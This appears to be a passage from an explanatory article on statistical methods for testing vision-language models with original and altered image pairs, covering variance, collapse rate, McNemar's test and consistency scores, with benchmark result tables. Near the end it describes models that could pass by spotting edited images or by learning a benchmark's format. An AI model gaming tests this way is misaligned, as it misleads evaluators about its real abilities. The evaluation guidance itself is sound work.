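Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it six times cuts the variance by five ninths. Repetition can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the evaluator chose.

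Turning sampling off is not a good substitute. The model may then always get right a question it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it would answer correctly 40% of the time. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, this removes the variance within each question but triples the variance between questions.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent either. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating them as independent makes the estimated error too small. The same applies to several edits of one picture. The 273 altered animal images in VLMBias, for instance, are 91 pictures at three sizes each. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

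Each image should also go into a new conversation. Zhu and colleagues showed some models the original image and then the altered one in the same conversation. The share of pairs that Qwen3.6-Plus got fully right fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, apparently because it often stuck to its first answer, while GPT-4o's share rose from 23.3% to 31.0%. Showing both images at once is also a problem because it can draw attention to the change. When Sun and colleagues did this with PriVE-Bench, seven of the eight models became more accurate, though by very different amounts.

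### Pair accuracy and collapse rate

VisualFLIP, published in June 2026, combines pair accuracy (both images right) with a second measure, the collapse rate:

collapse rate = pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer to both images / pairs with at least one right answer

The benchmark has 687 answer-reversing pairs. A program drew 515 of them from templates and computed both correct answers. An image generator made the other 172 by editing existing mathematical puzzles. The edits change a count, an attribute such as a color or printed value, a position, or a rule such as the angle of a mirror.

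Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models and also report ordinary accuracy per image. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three. Among pairs with exactly one right answer, it gives the share in which the model gave the same answer twice.

| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Half-right pairs with a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% | 54% |
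| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 49.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 75% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% | 76% |

The correct answers to the two images always differ, so a repeated answer can be right for only one of them. The collapse rate therefore depends on how many pairs the model gets half right and how often it repeats its answer in those pairs. GPT-5.5's rate is low mainly because it has few half-right pairs. In those pairs, it repeats its answer more often than Claude Opus 4.7 does in its own, although Claude Opus 4.7's collapse rate is twice as high.

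A model can also have a low collapse rate and poor accuracy. Kimi K2.6 has the lowest rate in the table but got fewer than half the pairs right. An empty answer never counts as a repeat, and Zhu and colleagues note that this lowers the rate for models whose replies are often cut off. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a collapse rate of about 29%, well below GPT-4o's.

The collapse rate alone does not measure familiarity. Most VisualFLIP puzzles, such as mazes and laser paths, have no usual answer, so a model that repeats its answer has probably missed the change. Consistent with this, the rate fell when the researchers changed more elements of the picture at once. In a test with familiar things, the evaluator should also report how often the repeated answer is the familiar one, as with the bias rate.

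### A worked example

Take an invented test of 200 answer-reversing pairs, in which the familiar answer is right for every original:

| | Altered image right | Altered image wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 112 | 68 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model answers correctly on 180 of the 200 original images (90%) and 120 of the 200 altered images (60%), a gap of 30 points. It answers correctly on both images in 112 of the 200 pairs, a pair accuracy of 56%. The average over all 400 images would be 75%, which is compatible with any pair accuracy from 50% to 75%.

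McNemar's test shows whether a gap this large could be chance. The 112 pairs that the model got fully right and the 12 that it got fully wrong don't favor either kind of image, so the test ignores them. If the edits made no difference, the other 76 pairs should split about evenly, 38 to 38. They split 68 to 8, and the test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

(68 − 8)² / (68 + 8) = 3600 / 76 ≈ 47.4

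Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 47.4 far less than once in a billion tests. Some researchers, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 45.8 here. This correction matters more when few pairs are half right. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions and favored the uncorrected test and a variant called the mid-p test over the traditional exact test.

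The 30-point gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22.5 to 37.5 points. The interval is needed because the test does not measure the size of the effect. Detecting smaller gaps requires more pairs or more consistent answers within pairs. With 200 pairs, a 5-point gap just reaches the 3.84 threshold if the half-right pairs split 18 to 8. If the model is less consistent and they split 25 to 15, the gap is still 5 points, but the statistic is only 2.5.

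These calculations use one right-or-wrong result per image. If the model answers each question several times, the evaluator can instead subtract its average score on each altered image from its average score on the original, then compute the standard error from the 200 differences.

The model answered at least one image correctly in 188 of the 200 pairs. If it gave the same answer to both images in 60 of those pairs, the collapse rate is 60/188 = 32%. In at most 8 of the 60, the repeated answer was correct only for the altered image. In the other 52 or more, it was the familiar answer, so at least 52 of the model's 80 errors on the altered images were the familiar answer.

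Poor perception could still explain the 30-point drop, so the controls are needed to test for it. Suppose accuracy on the controls falls from 84% to 78% after the same visual change. The change alone then accounts for about 6 of the 30 points, leaving 24 unexplained. With 200 control pairs, the standard error of that remainder is about 5.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 35 points.

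Reliance on familiar content is the leading explanation for the 24 points, because so many of the errors were the familiar answer. But as with the illusion controls, the subtraction assumes that the two effects add together. It also assumes that an extra bar is as easy to see as an extra arm. The evaluator could test this second assumption by having people answer both kinds of question at a glance and comparing their errors.

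### Requiring every answer to be right

For some uses, a model that is usually right is not good enough. Humanity's First Exam measures consistency by asking for six answers to each question and calculating the chance that four answers drawn from those six would all be right:

| Right answers out of six | Chance that four drawn answers are all right |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 7% |
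| 3 or fewer | 0% |

Kelly and colleagues multiply these chances across the four related questions in a group. A model that gets 23 of a group's 24 answers right has 96% accuracy on that group but a consistency score of 33%. The results below, from November 2026, use the highest reasoning effort tested for each model.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, vision questions |
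|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

The average consistency of 86% mentioned earlier comes from the first five rows. Some of the Claude models' shortfall is unrelated to vision, since refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency by 4.4 points.

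Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. The first group is more useful for finding shortcuts, because a model that relies on a familiar answer should give it nearly every time. Occasional errors look more like the instability that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured.

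Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the wrong answers. It labeled 8% of them as answers to a familiar version of the question, such as the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. This suggests that familiarity was a minor cause of failure on these questions, most of which don't have a familiar answer that conflicts with the picture. The 8% could be too low. If familiarity with the usual number causes a miscount, the answer alone may look like an ordinary counting error.

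Testers should report the model's reasoning effort with every score. Raising it from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

The same kind of score works for pairs of original and altered images, but it falls as the number of tries grows. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each image right on each try, it has only a 43% chance of getting both right on all four tries (0.9⁸). Evaluators can compare these scores only if they used the same number of tries.

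### What a pass does not prove

A model that gets all 200 pairs right could still fail on up to about 1.5% of similar pairs, at 95% confidence. The result also covers only the subjects and edits in the test. In VI-Probe, for example, Qwen3-VL-235B handled the Müller-Lyer lines but not the Ebbinghaus figure.

Passing the test also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a low collapse rate as robust behavior on their test, not as evidence of sound internal reasoning. If every altered starfish has one extra arm, a model could detect that the picture looks edited and answer "six" without counting. Edits that remove arms or add two would expose this shortcut. So would answer-preserving edits, which also make the picture look edited but leave the correct answer at five.

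Tests that use altered images can become less informative as developers train models on such images. *CF-VLM* (2025) describes one such training method, which uses small edits that change the meaning of a scene. After enough of this training, an image of a six-armed starfish is no longer unfamiliar, and a model may pass because it has learned what such tests look like. The model can also learn a benchmark's format, as the language models in Spiesberger and colleagues' study apparently did.

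So far, training has sometimes produced only small gains, even on the benchmark itself. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an added reward for answers that depended on the relevant part of the image. Averaged equally over the four kinds of edit, pair accuracy rose from 8.5% to 13.7% and the collapse rate fell from 48.8% to 42.6%. Training with a reward for correctness alone produced most of that improvement, with a pair accuracy of 12.2% and a collapse rate of 44.1%.

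A test should include kinds of change that the model's training left out, not just new pictures of the kind it trained on. If the training used animals with extra legs, for example, the test could include missing parts, reversed arrows in a food web or a new winning rule in a board game. Testers should also keep some of the pairs private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the other 432, so developers can see what the test is like but can't train on most of it.
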